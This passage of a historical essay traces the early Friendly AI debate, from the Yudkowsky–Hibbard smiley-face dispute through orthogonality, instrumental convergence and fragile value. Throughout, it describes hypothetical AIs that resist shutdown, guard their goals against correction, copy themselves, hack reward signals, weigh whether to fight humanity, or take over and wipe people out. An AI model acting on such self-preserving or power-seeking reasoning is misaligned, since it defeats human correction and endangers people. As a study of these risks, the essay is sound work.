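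Yudkowsky's explanation of why the recogniser would still be wrong is less convincing. He argued that a young AI can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody would tell it that they don't count, and by the time it could make them, its trainers' "frantic frowns" would be too few to matter. But the trainers could show it pictures of smiley faces, dolls and statues from the start, and Hibbard pointed out that even simple networks can learn to tell smiley faces from human ones. The better argument is that a superintelligence would consider an enormous number of possibilities that no trainer had listed, though the smiley face is a poor example because anybody who has heard of it can list it.

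In a 2004 paper, Hibbard had also changed his design so that the machine would keep relearning what human happiness looks like, with agreement from people as its reinforcement. Yudkowsky thought the new design still had a similar problem, because the machine might build tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard gave what was probably his best reply on 15 June. He wrote that people agree very widely about what a human is, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine whose reinforcement comes from agreeing with people will learn to classify things as they do.

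A superintelligence could surely learn what people would say about a speaker or a smiley face. Whether it would be bound by their answer depends on how it measures agreement. In the 2004 design, agreement comes from whatever the machine currently recognises as human. This would correct small errors as long as real people do the voting. But if the machine ever counted its own figures as human, those figures, which could soon be very numerous, would get votes too.

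### "Magical Categories" and the complexity of value

Yudkowsky gave the fullest version of the argument about examples in *Magical Categories* (2008). A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, each on or off, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept such as "smile" divides these images into those that fit it and those that don't, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. A huge number of these concepts will fit any realistic set of examples.

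Suppose the trainers label three smiles as positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative. Later the machine, now superintelligent, encounters a fourth smile and two molecular smiley faces. A concept that includes the molecular smiley faces and one that excludes them both fit the training examples perfectly. Which one the machine has learned depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalise in some ways and not others.

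The counting argument proves that examples alone can't guarantee that a learner gets the right concept, but it doesn't show that the learner will probably get a wrong one. Similarly, the number of possible minds doesn't show which mind the builders will get. Children learn what a smile is from a tiny fraction of the possible images, and nearly all of them agree on what counts as one.

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, raised a related objection in the comments. He thought intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions, so a superintelligence would not mistake smiling faces for happy people: "It's not that stupid." But he agreed that it could still turn the world into happy faces if that was its goal, and that this would be a bad goal to give it. His objection therefore concerns what the machine can understand and leaves its goal open. Language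 models now plainly understand a great deal about human values, and people still argue over the gap between understanding those values and having them as goals.

Of Yudkowsky's two examples from May 2003, only the drug depends on the complexity-of-value claim. The mannequins aren't happy, so they would be a disaster even if happiness were the only thing anyone valued. They illustrate a problem with learning a goal from examples. The drug might make people truly happy, so it is a disaster only if people value something besides happiness. Not everyone thinks it would be a disaster. In the comments on *the dreaded Maximum Fun Device*, a follow-up post from August 2008, one reader asked why people shouldn't just accept a universe of brains wired for maximum happiness.

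Most of the exchange was about learning, through the examples of the mannequins and the smiley faces. Robin Lee Powell, another SL4 subscriber, made the plainest statement of the complexity claim. On 7 June 2006 he suggested that Hibbard's machine would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. The next day he said that he had "a complex, rich moral system", whereas the AI had only the instruction to make humans happy, and that no amount of patching would make that instruction enough.

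Hibbard replied that people with their pleasure centres permanently on would not look satisfied with their lives to most of us. We expect a satisfied person to have love, meaningful work and intelligent conversation, and he thought the AI would share this judgement. His definition of happiness therefore included the many parts of what people want, and he trusted the machine to learn them.

Yudkowsky therefore had to explain why the AI might not learn them. In *Magical Categories* he argued that the boundary of a concept can depend on many values at once, including some that have never come up. His example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was bitterly disputed in public. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach an AI whether switching off her life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support,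 so the considerations that matter in her case had no effect on which pictures people would have labelled "alive". In this argument, complexity of value makes the goal harder to learn, which is a different objection from saying that the goal leaves something out.

Near the end of his essay, Yudkowsky also objected that even if the machine learned exactly which faces people call smiles, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. He spent only a few sentences of the long essay on this point, and did not argue it at length until "Value is Fragile" in 2009.

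Hibbard never accepted the smiley-face argument, but he gave up the design. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) wrote that a machine rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He treated this as a general problem with reinforcement learning that other researchers had already described, and he considered the smiley-face argument "moot". The failure he conceded is much closer to the one Schoon and Powell had warned him about. It could happen even if the machine recognised people and satisfaction perfectly and never mistook pictures for people.

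## How hard a Friendly AI was thought to be, 2001 to 2004

In 2001 Yudkowsky argued at length in *Creating Friendly AI* that a well-meant design could work. By May 2003 he was telling Hibbard, whose design was also well-meant, that it would kill everyone.

The 2001 document supports the weak reading of the default claim. Yudkowsky held that an AI whose goals don't involve people would turn their bodies into computing material along with everything else, and he gave this as the main reason to make sure the first superintelligence is Friendly. But he also thought people could do the necessary work and that there was not very much of it.

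### A tenth of the programming

Yudkowsky predicted that even a project racing for superintelligence would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. If a team that ignored Friendliness needed five years, a team of the same size that worked on it would need at most five and a half. He concluded that a project would gain little by ignoring Friendliness, and that differences in money or talent would matter more.

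The estimate covers the hours needed to implement an existing design. He allowed in the same passage that Friendliness may require deep understanding, even compared with what it takes to build an AI at all. He had no precedent to base the figure on, and called it a prediction of his theory.

He was also relaxed about convergent subgoals, the subgoals that help with nearly any goal, which he called "not a killer problem". Taking people apart might serve most goals, but that gives an AI no special reason to do it if its own goal counts against it.

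In the Riemann Hypothesis catastrophe, an AI turns the solar system into a computer to solve a mathematical problem. Yudkowsky saw two ways this could happen, one of which was that a Friendly AI might do it by mistake because it hadn't thought far enough ahead. He expected such mistakes to become rarer as the AI grew more intelligent, and thought that an AI able to convert the solar system would notice that doing so was unfriendly. Even a crude check, such as counting the grams of matter an action affects, could prompt it to think harder. He also argued that if such mistakes were a serious problem, programmers would first see plenty of harmless ones in the laboratory.

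The other way was for the programmers to make the theorem the AI's supergoal. He wrote that this would take "sheer gibbering stupidity" and total recklessness. But he added that subtler versions of the same error were common among people who worried about controlling AIs. They wanted to take something they valued as a means and build it into the machine as an end. So he already expected many sincere people to propose bad designs, though he thought anyone who understood the subject could avoid them.

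Yudkowsky had little patience with people who raised the problem without offering a solution. In October 2000, after Minsky attended a talk he gave on Friendly AI, Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that Minsky "hasn't gotten very far" and that he had "written him off unless something new pops up". According to Yudkowsky, Minsky worried that an AI asked to solve the Goldbach Conjecture, a problem about prime numbers, might wipe people out to stop them from interfering.

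That message also partly fills a gap in the history of Minsky's famous example, because it is a contemporary, though second-hand, report that he was saying something like it by 2000. In this version, the AI kills people to prevent interference, not because it wants the Earth's resources for more computers.

### Content, acquisition and structure

Yudkowsky's confidence came largely from the way he divided up the problem:

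- Content is what it takes for the AI to make a particular decision correctly.
- Acquisition is what it takes for the AI to be able to learn Friendliness.
- Structure is what it takes for the AI to want to learn it.

Most people who debated the morals of machines focused on content, such as which rules to put in. Yudkowsky thought that a theory of content was worse than useless without theories of acquisition and structure. He considered acquisition probably harder than structure, but it resembles the general problem of learning complicated things, which anyone must solve to build an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous. A more powerful AI can also apply more intelligence to learning what Friendliness is. That leaves only structure as an extra job, and he thought that structure contained a limited amount of complexity, much as human genes hold a limited amount of information for wiring up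 a memory system that then stores a lifetime of memories.

This division also gave Yudkowsky a way to handle the programmers' moral mistakes, which he thought were nearly certain. A well-structured AI would treat what its programmers told it as evidence about what is Friendly, not as the definition, so later evidence could outweigh a wrong answer. He suggested that someone who answered the AI's questions on gut instinct might even end up with the same AI as an expert would, though he stressed the word "might". Ideally the AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong. If someone later wrote a better document called *Creating Friendlier AI*, based on a completely different philosophy, the AI would redesign itself to match.

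This is a reasonable answer to errors of content, but it doesn't address errors of structure, because an AI that doesn't want correction won't change its goals when given evidence that they are wrong. Yudkowsky knew this, since he listed preserving the current supergoals among the convergent subgoals that designers have to avoid, and wrote that if the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, "you've already lost". Nearly all the danger was therefore in getting the structure wrong, and he expected the structure to be a small part of the job.

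### Cheap computers, rivals and invisible complexity

*Creating Friendly AI* is most pessimistic about growing computing power, which makes an AI easier to build because brute force can replace understanding, but doesn't help anyone invent a theory of Friendliness. In March 2001, when a single chip performed about a billion operations a second, Yudkowsky thought that it took more genius to build an AI than to make one Friendly. He hoped that this would still be true when AI first became barely possible, because anyone who could build an AI would then also be able to make it Friendly.

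He expected the order to reverse eventually. He thought any good hacker might be able to build an AI given vast computing power, and that somebody might even create one by accident on a machine with a thousand times the power of a human brain.

The estimate that Friendliness would take one hour in ten of the programmers' time holds only while the rest of the AI is hard to build. If fast computers can evolve an AI by trial and error, teaching it Friendliness takes up most of their time. Rival projects then become a serious problem, because a project that skips this work will finish first. Yudkowsky thought that humanity might survive if there were ten leading projects, "but not a hundred". As an invented example, if each project independently has a 95% chance of taking Friendliness seriously, the chance that all of them do is about 60% with ten projects and about 0.6% with a hundred.

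He also recognised how complicated human morality is. He wrote that the part people argue about is only "the icing on the cake", and that the mental machinery they use to argue, which nobody notices because everybody has it, is far harder to duplicate. The Riemann Hypothesis story shocks an audience only because everyone already knows that killing people for a proof is unfriendly. In 2001 he found this encouraging, because if someone could build an AI that fully understood the machinery, its designers might not have to compromise at all.

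He still thought it would be best to create Friendly AI soon after computers became fast enough, because later computers would mostly help careless people. He believed that a ban would give the advantage to groups that cared less about safety, and that legislators would end up requiring "nonoverridable Asimov Laws", which wouldn't work. He never estimated the chance of failure. The document compares a 20% existential risk with a 90% one, but only to show that people who panic about the smaller risk may run into the larger one.

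### "The hard part"

The tone was very different three years later. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay dated May 2004, Yudkowsky (2004) set out what he now thought a Friendly AI should do. He first posted it on SL4's wiki as "Collective Volition". In his announcement, preserved in the Foresight Institute's *Update to Friendly AI theory* (2004), he joked that if he heard no objections before the Singularity, he would assume that the whole human species was fine with the plan.

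The essay itself opens with three problems that anyone building a Friendly AI has to solve. They concern an "abstract invariant", meaning whatever the AI continues to aim at while it rewrites the rest of itself:

1. Keep the invariant fixed as the AI modifies itself. Yudkowsky considered this relatively straightforward in theory.
2. Choose something nice for the AI to do. He placed this about midway in difficulty between the other two.
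3. Design a framework for an invariant that "doesn't automatically wipe out the human species". He called this "the hard part".

In 2001 he had thought that only gross stupidity could make a goal like solving the Riemann Hypothesis an AI's supergoal. He now expected extinction unless the designers solved the hardest of three problems. His two examples of failure were AIs designed to please people. An AI whose users press a reward button when they are satisfied might fill the solar system with ever-larger numbers representing its total reward. An AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

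He compared this with "the easier problem" of wiping out humanity, for which he gave four methods. Researchers could tack together things that happen to work until the result improves itself. They could use directed evolution, which doesn't hold any goal steady, or rely on enormous computing power. Or they could have a rigorous theory of self-improvement, and be neither ignorant nor reckless about AI in general, but still choose a goal that doesn't do what they think it does.

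Yudkowsky made the same point about good intentions when people asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda wrote an AI. He replied that the solar system would fill up with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He was more worried about brilliant, well-intentioned university researchers with millions of dollars in venture capital. "The outcome is exactly the same", he wrote, and the researchers were far more likely to get there first. Near the end he wrote that the Earth was currently "scheduled to vanish in a puff of tiny smiley faces", in response to people who wanted to argue about what a Friendly AI would choose.

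This is the strong reading of the default claim, though he wrote that failure was not inevitable and that "someone who rises to the challenge can do better". But he knew of at most one project with the necessary moral caution, presumably his own. He also thought any particular dabbler was unlikely to build an AI. He saw the danger in the large number of dabblers and in computers that made the job easier every year.

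The essay states the strong reading but does little to defend it. The smiley faces and the reward button show how two crude designs might fail, but Yudkowsky left out the technical side, where he would have had to show that better designs fail too. Someone who still believed the 2001 argument could answer that a well-structured AI would ask what its builders had meant by smiles. Yudkowsky still told readers to concentrate on structure rather than content, though he had changed his mind about how hard the structure was.

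In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) considered the new theory an improvement because it no longer relied on undefined words such as "good" and "mistaken". He still objected, as he had in 2003, that it paid too little attention to politics before the Singularity.

### Why a list of values would not do

Most people who proposed a morality for AI, Yudkowsky complained, had thought of four great principles or ten commandments, and none of them asked what would happen if the principles were wrong. He gave a rough mathematical version of the objection. Suppose that what people care about is a sum of many parts:

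U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

The number 245 is only illustrative, but he thought human psychology contained hundreds of drives. A programmer who writes ten commandments gives the AI only ten parts, V₁ to V₁₀, each an imperfect copy of the human original. The AI will ignore parts 11 to 245 completely. If liberty is number 11, the AI will give up all of it for the smallest gain in safety, because liberty adds nothing to its total.

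This is a fairly exact statement of the complexity-of-value claim, but it doesn't lead to extinction. Yudkowsky himself said that an AI that protects people at the cost of their freedom would produce something like Williamson's "With Folded Hands". He thought that outcome improbable, because it requires the ten parts to reach the AI more or less intact. Commandments make sense to human students because they share the emotions behind them. An AI that received only the words might pursue something that fits the words and has nothing to do with people. He wrote of the dabblers, "Mostly, they're just gonna kill ya". He therefore expected extinction because he thought goals would go wrong in transfer. Incomplete lists were a further problem for anyone who got past that.

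His own proposal, which avoids lists, is that the AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agree. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so handing him box A does what he asked without really helping him.

On 12 June, Yudkowsky explained on SL4 why even copying everything people want would not be enough. An AI with the fixed goal of satisfying human desires might alter people so that their desires were easy to satisfy. People also don't have consistent desires that anyone could copy, so he wanted the AI to approximate what humanity would *decide*. He wasn't sure how to define this formally.

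This plan keeps much of the hope of 2001. The first version only has to be good enough to ask humanity what should replace it, so the programmers "do not need to get the dynamic exactly right the first time". He would not even write a bill of rights into it, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He also considered a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or switch the AI off. But the programmers would have to solve the hard part before any of these corrections could help.

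### When Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky dated the change in two essays, listed under 25 and 30 September 2008 on GreaterWrong (2008), an alternative site for reading the LessWrong forum. In the earlier essay, *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he traced it to a science fiction story he was trying to write. The plot involved a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without any intelligence behind it. This gave him a third example alongside human intelligence and natural selection, and he generalised from the three to the idea of an optimization process, which "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

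Yudkowsky came to see a mind as a kind of engine, with a model that connects actions to outcomes and a function that ranks those outcomes. With a different function, the same engine would steer the world toward different outcomes. He then realized that the AI he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity for nothing, filling the universe with general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

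The later essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* dates this realisation to "late 2002". Yudkowsky wrote that he had already accepted Friendly AI as a consideration, but had believed in failure no more than a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt believes in car accidents. Now he saw how small the target was among all possible designs, and that being a nice person with the best project available would not save him, because "Nature was allowed to kill me". He decided he was not ready to write code.

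The date is uncertain. In the earlier essay, Yudkowsky admitted that he was not sure of the order of events, "let alone what year", and that people who were there had already corrected him once. LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* puts the final change in 2003. A reader of the second essay quoted a statement from 9 December 2002, in which Yudkowsky wanted research organisations to pursue human intelligence enhancement, and asked whether he had written it before or after the realisation. Either is possible. Enhancement would appeal to someone who had just lost faith in his AI plans, but Yudkowsky also mentioned in the statement that he had thought of his ideas for it before he specialised in AI.

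His memory of 2001 also slightly understates the danger he described at the time. He recalled treating Friendly AI as something to do "just to be sure", without knowing whether a superintelligence could turn everything into paperclips. But *Creating Friendly AI* had described the conversion of the whole solar system and said that most forms of unFriendly AI would mean sudden extinction. The seat-belt comparison fits the evidence better, since it describes someone who accepts a danger in theory but doesn't feel it.

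*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contains an earlier recollection, written less than two years after the supposed change. Yudkowsky wrote that he made a huge philosophical blunder about morality at sixteen and took until twenty to admit that there was a problem. He turned twenty in September 1999, which roughly fits his posts from 2000. This recollection concerns his discovery that an AI's goals needed work at all. It explains how he reached the weak reading, but he didn't mention a second shock in late 2002.

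On 24 April 2002, Yudkowsky wrote on the Extropians list that an AI that uploads people without their consent, as an alternative to exterminating them, would be "friendly but not Friendly". This is a strict standard for Friendliness, but it isn't a prediction that AI would fail to meet it.

By 29 May 2003 he clearly expected at least some sincere attempts to fail. In the message about mannequins that Hibbard quoted, he called the result an "invisible, silent kill". Two years earlier he had expected small mistakes in the laboratory to give a warning. The two remarks don't strictly contradict each other, because the earlier one was about an AI with good goals that miscalculates and the later one was about an AI with a bad goal. But in 2001 he had hardly worried that a careful team would give an AI a bad goal without noticing. In another passage from 29 May 2003, he wrote that people with a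 democratic mandate lacked the humility "in the face of Nature" to survive the Singularity. The language is close to that of the 2008 essay, which is some evidence that the realisation came before May 2003.

His jokes that autumn were less grim. *HUMOR* (Yudkowsky, 2003), posted to SL4, gives a table of Friendly AI failures for a role-playing game, in which players roll three ten-sided dice to see what goes wrong. The AI may move the human species into a random fantasy novel, or grant wishes only through a bureaucracy with a post-office box in Minnesota. None of the results is plain extinction. But a joke is poor evidence of what anyone expects, and these may be the failures of a team that solved the technical problems and then made a mistake at the end, which he later described as the rarer kind of failure.

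His institute did not sound desperate in public either. In *The SIAI Voice*, a bulletin sent on 18 May, Emerson (2004) reported "strong progress" on a formal theory of Friendliness and invited programmers to apply for the development team, which had two confirmed members. Emerson was also asking for donations, so some optimism is to be expected. But the bulletin described the design for the AI itself as close to completion, with "a great deal of work" left on Friendliness, which is hard to reconcile with the old estimate of one hour in ten. It now called *Creating Friendly AI* an "informal precursor".

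The institute now promised not to start any project that might threaten humanity's existence until somebody had proved that the net result would be good for everyone. Nine days later Metaqualia, an SL4 subscriber, discussed a conversation in which somebody called James had told Yudkowsky that he couldn't see how to make an AI "provably safe". If it couldn't be done, the institute's policy would prevent it from ever starting such a project.

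The change therefore happened between June 2001 and May 2003, probably after April 2002. Yudkowsky's messages to Hibbard come close to the strong reading, but in the plainest of them he condemns only one design. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* is the earliest text found so far that applies that reading to well-meaning builders in general. An earlier statement may well exist, most likely among his SL4 posts from the winter of 2002 to 2003.

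## How the claims were restated between 2006 and 2014

Yudkowsky later disowned most of what he had written before his change of mind. On his website, he calls everything dated 2002 or earlier, including *Creating Friendly AI*, "completely obsolete". Between 2006 and 2014, he, Bostrom and a few others restated the old claims for people who had never read the mailing lists.

Yudkowsky's main restatement is "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", the book chapter in which he criticised Hibbard. In a draft dated 31 August 2006, he wrote that he knew of no major works on the subject to cite (Yudkowsky, 2006). His own page for the chapter gives a copyright date of 2007 (Yudkowsky, 2008), and the book, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, came out in 2008, so the usual citation dates the text two years too late.

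| Claim | Early form | Later form | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind variety | A superintelligence need not be moral (1998) | Mind design space (2006), orthogonality thesis (2012) | Bostrom stated it exactly and answered believers in objective morality, but made no claim about *most* minds |
| Indifference | An AI turns the solar system into a computer (2001) | The line about atoms (2006), basic AI drives (2008), instrumental convergence (2012) | A better phrase, then a more general argument with explicit exceptions |
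| Complexity of value | An AI with ten commandments ignores everything else people want (2004) | Fragility of value (2009), Russell's unconstrained variables (2014) | The stronger claim that a single omission can ruin everything |
| Power premise | Hard takeoff (2001) | The comparison with a nuclear pile (2006) | An analogy, but no new evidence |

### Possible minds and likely minds

In 2001 Yudkowsky had contrasted human psychology with "minds in general". In the 2006 chapter he presented this contrast as a map of "mind design space". A tiny circle in one corner holds all humans, a larger but still tiny circle around it holds all biological life, and the rest of the huge map holds other possible minds. He wrote that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

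Yudkowsky also explained why people find the claim hard to believe. Suppose that a complicated organ needs ten genes, and that half the population has each one. Only one individual in 1,024 then has the whole organ, so natural selection has little chance to favor it. Complicated machinery can evolve only from genes that nearly everybody shares, which is why all humans have much the same mental equipment. Since people have never dealt with any other kind of powerful intelligence, they predict what a mind will do by imagining themselves in its position. He cited an experiment by Barrett and Keil in which people heard stories about "Uncomp", a computer whose sensors covered the whole Earth, and still pictured it as something like a person.

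Yudkowsky concluded that people can't predict what an AI will do by asking what they would do in its place. This argument applies equally to the resentful robots of science fiction and to his own earlier belief in ethical Powers, but it doesn't show how likely a bad outcome is.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its best-known form, the orthogonality thesis. He asked the reader to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point is, in principle, a possible agent. He allowed a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system may not be able to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

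In 2012 Bostrom gave a much better defence of the distinction he had drawn in December 1998 between knowing what is good and wanting it. Yudkowsky had replied in 1998 that if there were moral truths, superintelligences would be bound by them. Bostrom's new argument allowed for objective moral facts, and even for the possibility that anybody who fully understands them wants to act on them. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent could have a great deal of that skill and still lack whatever further faculty it takes to grasp moral facts. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. This man may well be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

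The defence succeeds partly because of how Bostrom defined intelligence. Anyone who objects that a superintelligence with a good enough understanding of everything else would also understand morality still has to explain why that understanding would change its goals.

The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which are likely. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), John Danaher pointed out how much the argument depended on Bostrom's claim that an AI "could be" programmed with stable and overwhelming final goals. Bostrom himself noted in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal, including one that respects people. He also thought that if designers could install the goal they wanted, one could predict the AI's behaviour from that goal.

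Bostrom made one remark about likelihood, that it is "probably technically easier" to build a superintelligence that only wants to calculate the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare. The claim that unfriendly AI is the default outcome depends more on this remark than on his orthogonality thesis. But ease is only one influence on what people build, and hardly anyone would pay for a superintelligence that only calculates pi.

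A natural objection to the argument is that builders don't choose minds at random. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, a later reference page, supposes that a mind involves at least a billion yes-or-no design choices, which gives at least 2^1,000,000,000 possible designs. That number is a good reason to distrust any claim about *every* possible AI, but it doesn't show how likely builders are to choose a bad design, just as the many ways of piling up steel that don't make a bridge don't show how likely engineers are to fail at building one.

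Yudkowsky's chapter contains a reply, though he was making a point about prediction. Civil engineers, he wrote, don't need to know whether an arbitrary structure would hold a 30-ton vehicle, because they choose a design they understand. He feared that AI researchers would instead accumulate algorithms that happened to work, without understanding the combined system, and still believe it was friendly. Their choice would not be random, but they wouldn't really be choosing the AI's goals. Ordinary programmers also work without full understanding, and they succeed because they can watch a program fail and fix it. The reply is much weaker if people can correct the AI after a serious failure, so it also depends on the power premise.

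### Atoms, drives and convergent goals

The indifference claim needed the least revision. Bostrom had stated nearly all of it in February 1999, and Yudkowsky had written in 2001 that an AI whose goals don't involve people would turn their bodies into computing material. In the 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky used an image dating from 1998, of people as spare atoms, in the wording that people remember: the AI feels no hatred or love for anyone, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

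Just before that line, he wrote that an AI able to rearrange all the matter in the solar system would be fatal to people unless it specifically took into account how the rearrangement affected them. This is the weak reading of the default claim. A later exchange on Econlib, an economics website, restated the line about atoms in terms of opportunity cost: a paperclip maker that leaves a person alive forgoes the paperclips it could have made from that person's atoms.

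The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the argument more general in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). His opening example was a harmless-sounding robot that plays chess. A robot that is switched off can't win games, and one with more computers can find better moves. "Without special precautions", he wrote, it will resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources with no regard for anyone's safety. He argued that nobody has to program these behaviours, because they come from "the intrinsic nature of goal driven systems". Yudkowsky had listed convergent subgoals in 2001, but Omohundro argued from economic theory, in which an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising a single quantity.

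Omohundro defined drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so his definition supports only the weak reading, not the strong one. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore missed this in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, where he attributed to Omohundro the conviction that every AI will turn into a "gobbling psychopath", no matter how well its makers design it.

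Bostrom disliked the word "drive", since people file their tax returns every year without having a drive to do so. His own instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue convergent subgoals, of which he discussed five:

- staying in existence
- keeping the same final goals
- becoming more intelligent
- developing better technology
- acquiring resources

The second item is Yudkowsky's own 1999 argument with a different example: Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because the present Gandhi doesn't want people to die.

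Bostrom had meanwhile found exceptions that make the claim "an AI will never change its goals" too strong. An agent might change its goals to show possible partners that it will keep its promises, or because others care what its goals are. It might have a final goal about its own character, such as becoming compassionate. It might also discard part of a goal if storing that part takes more resources than its likely importance justifies. None of these gives an agent a reason to start caring about people in general.

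His argument for unlimited resource acquisition applies even to some modest goals. An agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet could still use the rest of the galaxy to build computers for planning and defences for the planet. Once it can make probes that copy themselves, it only has to build the first one. He added in a footnote that people might be threats and "certainly constitute physical resources".

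Bostrom limited this conclusion mainly to a superintelligence with no serious rivals, and thought the case of several competing agents was too complicated to settle. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, had examined an AI that might defeat humanity but could not be confident of doing so. He argued that such an AI is less dangerous than the analysis of very powerful AIs suggests, because it is less likely to win and has less reason to fight.

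Suppose an AI values victory at 1, defeat at 0 and peaceful cooperation at *c*, and that it would win a conflict with probability *p*. Fighting is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the AI fights only if *p* is greater than *c*. If it values cooperation at 30% of victory, it will cooperate unless its chance of winning is above 30%. People could make it safer by offering it better terms. But an AI that is almost certain to win will fight unless cooperation gives it nearly everything, so indifference is most dangerous when the power premise is true.

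These arguments remained informal for some time. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares still described them as "primarily philosophical" before offering a mathematical model.

### The nuclear pile

For the power premise, Yudkowsky's chapter compared self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor. In December 1942, physicists in Chicago piled up layers of graphite and uranium until each fission caused, on average, slightly more than one further fission. Yudkowsky contrasted an AI in which each improvement leads to 0.9994 further improvements with one in which each leads to 1.0006.

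In the first case, a single improvement leads to a chain of 1 / (1 − 0.9994), or about 1,667, improvements before the process dies out. In the second, the expected chain never ends. The builders may have changed almost nothing between the two, just as the physicists had added their layers slowly and steadily.

This shows how a sudden jump could follow from gradual work, but not that AI has such a threshold or that the factor would stay above 1 as the easy improvements ran out. Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't calculate the odds. He thought sharp jumps were likely, and he wanted a strategy that would not make things worse if none came.

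### Fragile value

Yudkowsky's 2004 argument about ten commandments had treated human values as a sum of hundreds of parts. In *Value is Fragile*, an essay from 29 January 2009, he went further, writing that a future whose guiding goals don't inherit human morals reliably and in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". He argued that losing a single part of human value would be enough to cause this, for some of the parts.

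Yudkowsky gave three examples. A mind with nearly all our values except boredom might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. A mind that valued our feelings, but not the things they are about, might feel that it had made a great discovery or helped a friend without having done either. A third mind might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he wasn't sure this was possible.

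Yudkowsky's argument here is a reply to those who, like Moravec, would be content for strange new minds to inherit the universe, and is not about killing people. He wrote that he would welcome a civilisation of beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand, but didn't expect to get one by leaving the matter to chance. He thought the likely result would be dull and pointless.

Some readers objected that boredom would emerge in almost any capable agent, because an agent that keeps repeating itself stops learning. Yudkowsky had anticipated this in the essay, arguing that an agent needs to explore only as much as is useful and can then stick forever with the best option it has found, whereas humans want novelty even when it has no further use.

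Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Peter Norvig described Yudkowsky's chapter in their textbook, the leading one in AI. The passage that *Friendly artificial intelligence* quotes from it presents the problem as one of designing checks and balances for systems that learn and change, which makes it sound rather more manageable than Yudkowsky had. In November 2014, Russell gave a reason why a neglected value might suffer so badly. He was commenting on *The Myth Of AI*, an Edge conversation in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier compared belief in AI to a religion that benefits an elite.

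In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) considered a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be very bad. He compared this to the genie and the sorcerer's apprentice, much as Wiener had in 1960.

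Suppose that an AI divides 100 acres between farms (F), housing (H) and parks (P), and that its builders forgot to include parks in its goal. It maximises √F + √H, so each extra acre of farms or housing adds a little less than the one before. The total is highest with 50 acres of farms, 50 of housing and no parks. The AI would choose this plan without any hostility to parks, because each acre of park would add to the total if it were used for farms or housing instead.

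How bad this is depends on how the three things combine in what people want. The table compares two possibilities. The true value is either the sum √F + √H + √P or the product F × H × P, which makes the outcome worthless if any of the three is zero. Both columns give percentages of the best possible result.

| What the AI counts | Farms | Housing | Parks | True value if a sum | True value if a product |
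|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 100% | 100% |
| Parks at a tenth of their proper weight | 49.75 | 49.75 | 0.5 | 86% | 3% |
| Farms and housing only | 50 | 50 | 0 | 82% | 0% |

Russell's point holds in both columns, since the AI leaves no parks in either case. Yudkowsky's 2009 claim requires something like the last column, at least for some human values. His examples make that plausible for boredom and conscious experience, but he didn't argue it in general. He wrote that a full defence would draw on three-quarters of his blog posts, and that he might write it up another week.

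The word "often" in Russell's sentence also matters. The AI gives up the parks because they compete for land. If it also chose the colour of the roofs, and all paint cost the same, it would have no reason to choose an extreme colour. The Alignment Forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* adds that the result is less obvious if the AI only has to reach ordinary values of the things it does count. An AI that needed just 20 acres of farms and 20 of housing could leave 60 acres as parks.

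Bostrom had considered a similar case in *The Superintelligent Will*. An AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking the count forever, acquiring more resources to do so, because each check makes success slightly more certain. Similarly, the land planner might take the spare 60 acres as insurance against a bad harvest. But this follows only if the AI maximises its probability of success and gives up nothing it values by making the extra effort, so a modest goal could be safe in an AI that stops at "good enough".

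### The "Scary Idea"

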